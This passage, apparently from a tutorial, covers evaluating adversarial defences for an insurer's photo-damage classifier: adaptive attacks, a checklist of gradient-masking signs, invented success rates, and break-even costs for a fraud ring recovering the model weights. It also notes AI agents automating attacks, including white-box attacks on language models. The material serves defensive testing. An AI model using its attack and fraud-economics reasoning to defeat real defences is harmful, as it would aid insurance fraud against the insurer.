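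AI agents can now automate adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that this was impossible, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen of their defences. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the paper and code for each of 51 defence implementations and asked for images that defeated it. In the paper's final version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the defences in their original research code and 87% of those rewritten as teaching exercises. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Developers can now have agents attack a defence before release, but they should expect fraud rings to use agents too.

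Recent evaluations still find defences that withstand fixed attacks but fail against attacks adapted to them. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) studies attackers who use their own classifiers to analyse a chip's power consumption. At its strongest setting, a defence that distorted the data by a fixed public rule held one such classifier to 45.5% accuracy, but retraining the classifier on distorted data raised this to 56.5%. The paper does not claim security against adaptive attackers. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training images. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks, and simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more about the images.

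An adaptive test can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct each image before classifying it. One had seemed robust only because its gradients were hidden, and adaptive attacks defeated it. Another, which reconstructs more realistic images, lost little accuracy. Attacks that used its true gradients were usually the most effective or close to it, as a tester would expect if the gradients were not hidden.

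### Signs of a faulty test

The first five rows below are the signs of misleading gradients that Athalye and colleagues list. The remaining rows come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

| What the tester sees | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| An attack from the shipped weights does worse than one from a surrogate | Anyone with the shipped weights can use the surrogate's attack as well |
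| On the shipped weights, one large step does better than many small ones | Many steps allow the attack to correct its course |
| Success does not rise with the budget | Every change allowed at 4 out of 255 is also allowed at 8 |
| Some photos resist an attack with no budget at all | The attacker could replace the whole photo with a picture of a dent |
| Random noise fools the model where the gradient attack fails | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
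| Doubling the number of steps still raises success | The tester stopped the attack too early |
| An attacker who knows the defence does worse than one who does not | The informed attacker could ignore that knowledge |
| The attack fails on the undefended model | The attack itself does not work |

A single large step that fools the model more often than many small steps is a warning sign only when the attacks are computed on the shipped weights. In the comparison of transfer attacks, a single-step attack computed on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 48.2% of the time, more often than the standard many-step attack, because the many-step attack had overfitted to ResNet-50.

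Averages can hide these signs, so the tester should compare attacks photo by photo. Two attacks may each fool the model on 30% of the photos, but if the surrogate's attack succeeds on many photos where the white-box attack fails, the white-box attack needs to be improved.

A test can show none of the five signs and still be wrong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the signs as proof that gradients were sound, although the signs do not cover every case. The presence of a sign does not prove that the defence is useless either, because correcting the attack may make it only slightly more successful.

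### The insurer's results on 400 photos

Suppose that the insurer defends its model by scrambling the pixels with a secret key and fine-tuning every layer on scrambled photos. It also encrypts the model file and stops the app from showing a label before the customer submits the claim. The table gives invented success rates with 95% intervals:

| Attack computed on | Cost of obtaining the model after the defence | Success before | Success after |
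|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated public model | None | 12% ± 3 | 8% ± 3 |
| Public parent | None | 31% ± 4.5 | 9% ± 3 |
| Adapted surrogate | Similar photos and a day of training | 44% ± 5 | 9% ± 3 |
| Shipped weights (and key) | €5,000 | 96% ± 2 | 95% ± 2 |

Before the defence, the parent's weights added 19 percentage points to what the attacker could achieve with an unrelated model. The interval around the parent's 31% is

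1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 400) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points either way. With 100 photos it would have been 9 points. The calculation treats the photos as independent, so 400 photos of the same 40 cars would give a less certain result.

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of photos. A better attack could raise the 31% by far more than 4.5 points, and testing more photos would not reveal this.

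A tester who tries several attacks also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose one attack from the parent works on 124 of 400 photos, another works on 100, and both work on 60. At least one attack then works on 164 photos, or 41%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way, by the best attack for each photo. This suits an attacker who has the shipped weights and can check which version works before submitting it. A public-weights attacker with one submission can't check, so the right figure is 31%, the success rate of the better single attack. The 41% figure applies to that attacker only if they can submit both versions.

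The defence reduced the success rate of attacks made with the parent model from 31% to 9%, about the same as for attacks made with an unrelated model. But it made almost no difference to an attacker with the shipped weights, who fooled the model with 384 photos before the defence and 380 after. The insurer now has to estimate how soon an attacker would find it worthwhile to get those weights.

### When it pays to recover the weights

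Suppose that recovering the weights takes €5,000 of the €10,000 allowed earlier for recovering them and building an attack. The other €5,000 does not affect the comparison, because an attacker who uses the parent also has to build an attack. A fraud ring keeps €300 of the €400 it gains from each successful claim and passes €100 to the customer whose account it uses.

If the server pays every claim labelled "dent", an attempt based on the parent earns an average of 0.09 × €300 = €27. With the shipped weights, it earns 0.95 × €300 = €285. Recovery therefore adds €258 per attempt, and

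5,000 / 258 ≈ 19.4,

so it pays for itself after 20 attempts.

A higher break-even number is not always better for the insurer. At the same recovery cost, the number before the defence would have been 26, because the parent already worked well enough to make the shipped weights less valuable. If an adapted surrogate succeeded 60% of the time against the new defence, recovering the weights would take 48 attempts to break even, but the insurer would be losing money to attackers who had never touched its model file. The insurer therefore needs both the break-even number and the success rate of the best attack that doesn't require recovering the weights.

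Payment rules and cooperation between attackers change the calculation:

| Change | Gain per attempt from recovery | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | €258 | 20 |
| The insurer audits 20% of "dent" claims before paying | €206.40 | 25 |
| The insurer caps the extra automatic payment at €250 | €129 | 39 |
| Both of these | €103.20 | 49 |
| Ten rings split the cost of recovery, with no audits or cap | €258 | 2 each |
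| Ten rings split the cost, with audits and the cap | €103.20 | 5 each |

The audit row assumes that an audited claim earns nothing and has no further consequence. Audits deter much more if the insurer investigates after finding a scratch labelled "dent". Each attempt with the shipped weights has a 19% chance of leading to an audit, so a ring making 25 attempts has only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding audits entirely. The insurer would still have to connect the ring's accounts to stop all of them.

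Limiting each customer to one automatic dent payment per year does not change the figure of 20, but it means a ring would need about 20 accounts.

Whether someone shares the weights and key matters more than the insurer's audits or caps. If they are published, the next attacker spends nothing to recover them and profits from the first attempt. The audits and caps then limit the loss from each claim but no longer discourage anyone from trying.

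The €5,000 is also the least certain number in the calculation. Across the intervals around 95% and 9%, the result varies only between about 19 and 21 attempts, but it would be 8 if recovery cost €2,000 and 78 if it cost €20,000. The insurer could get a better estimate by paying an outside tester to recover the weights and recording the time and money spent.

An attack's computing time matters less. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Even an hour on a rented graphics card would cost a ring little compared with the €258 it gains per attempt.

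### Writing the threat-model statement

A vague statement might read: "The model has advanced protection and resists 91% of adversarial attacks." The 91% is correct for attacks from the public parent, but a reader would not know that, and would have no way of telling when it had stopped being true. A usable statement for the same model would be:

> The attacker wants the server to pay for a dent when the photo shows a scratch. The attacker knows how the defence works, may change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and sees no label before submitting a claim. With the shipped weights and key, this attacker succeeds on 95% of photos. To limit the loss, the insurer relies on auditing 20% of "dent" claims and allowing each customer only one automatic dent payment per year. With only public weights, the best attack tested succeeds on 9% of photos (6% to 12%), and recovering the shipped weights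 costs an estimated €5,000. The 9% figure no longer holds once anyone outside the company can run the shipped model, or compute its gradients, without submitting a claim. The insurer will then send every "dent" claim to an assessor until it has replaced the model and repeated the test.

The 9% figure is void once an attacker can either read the model's weights or just run the model, because someone who can try photos privately may not need gradients. With a model on customers' phones, this could happen without the insurer noticing, but audits are one way to detect it. If the share of audited "dent" claims that show only a scratch starts to rise, the insurer should stop relying on the 9% while it looks for the cause.
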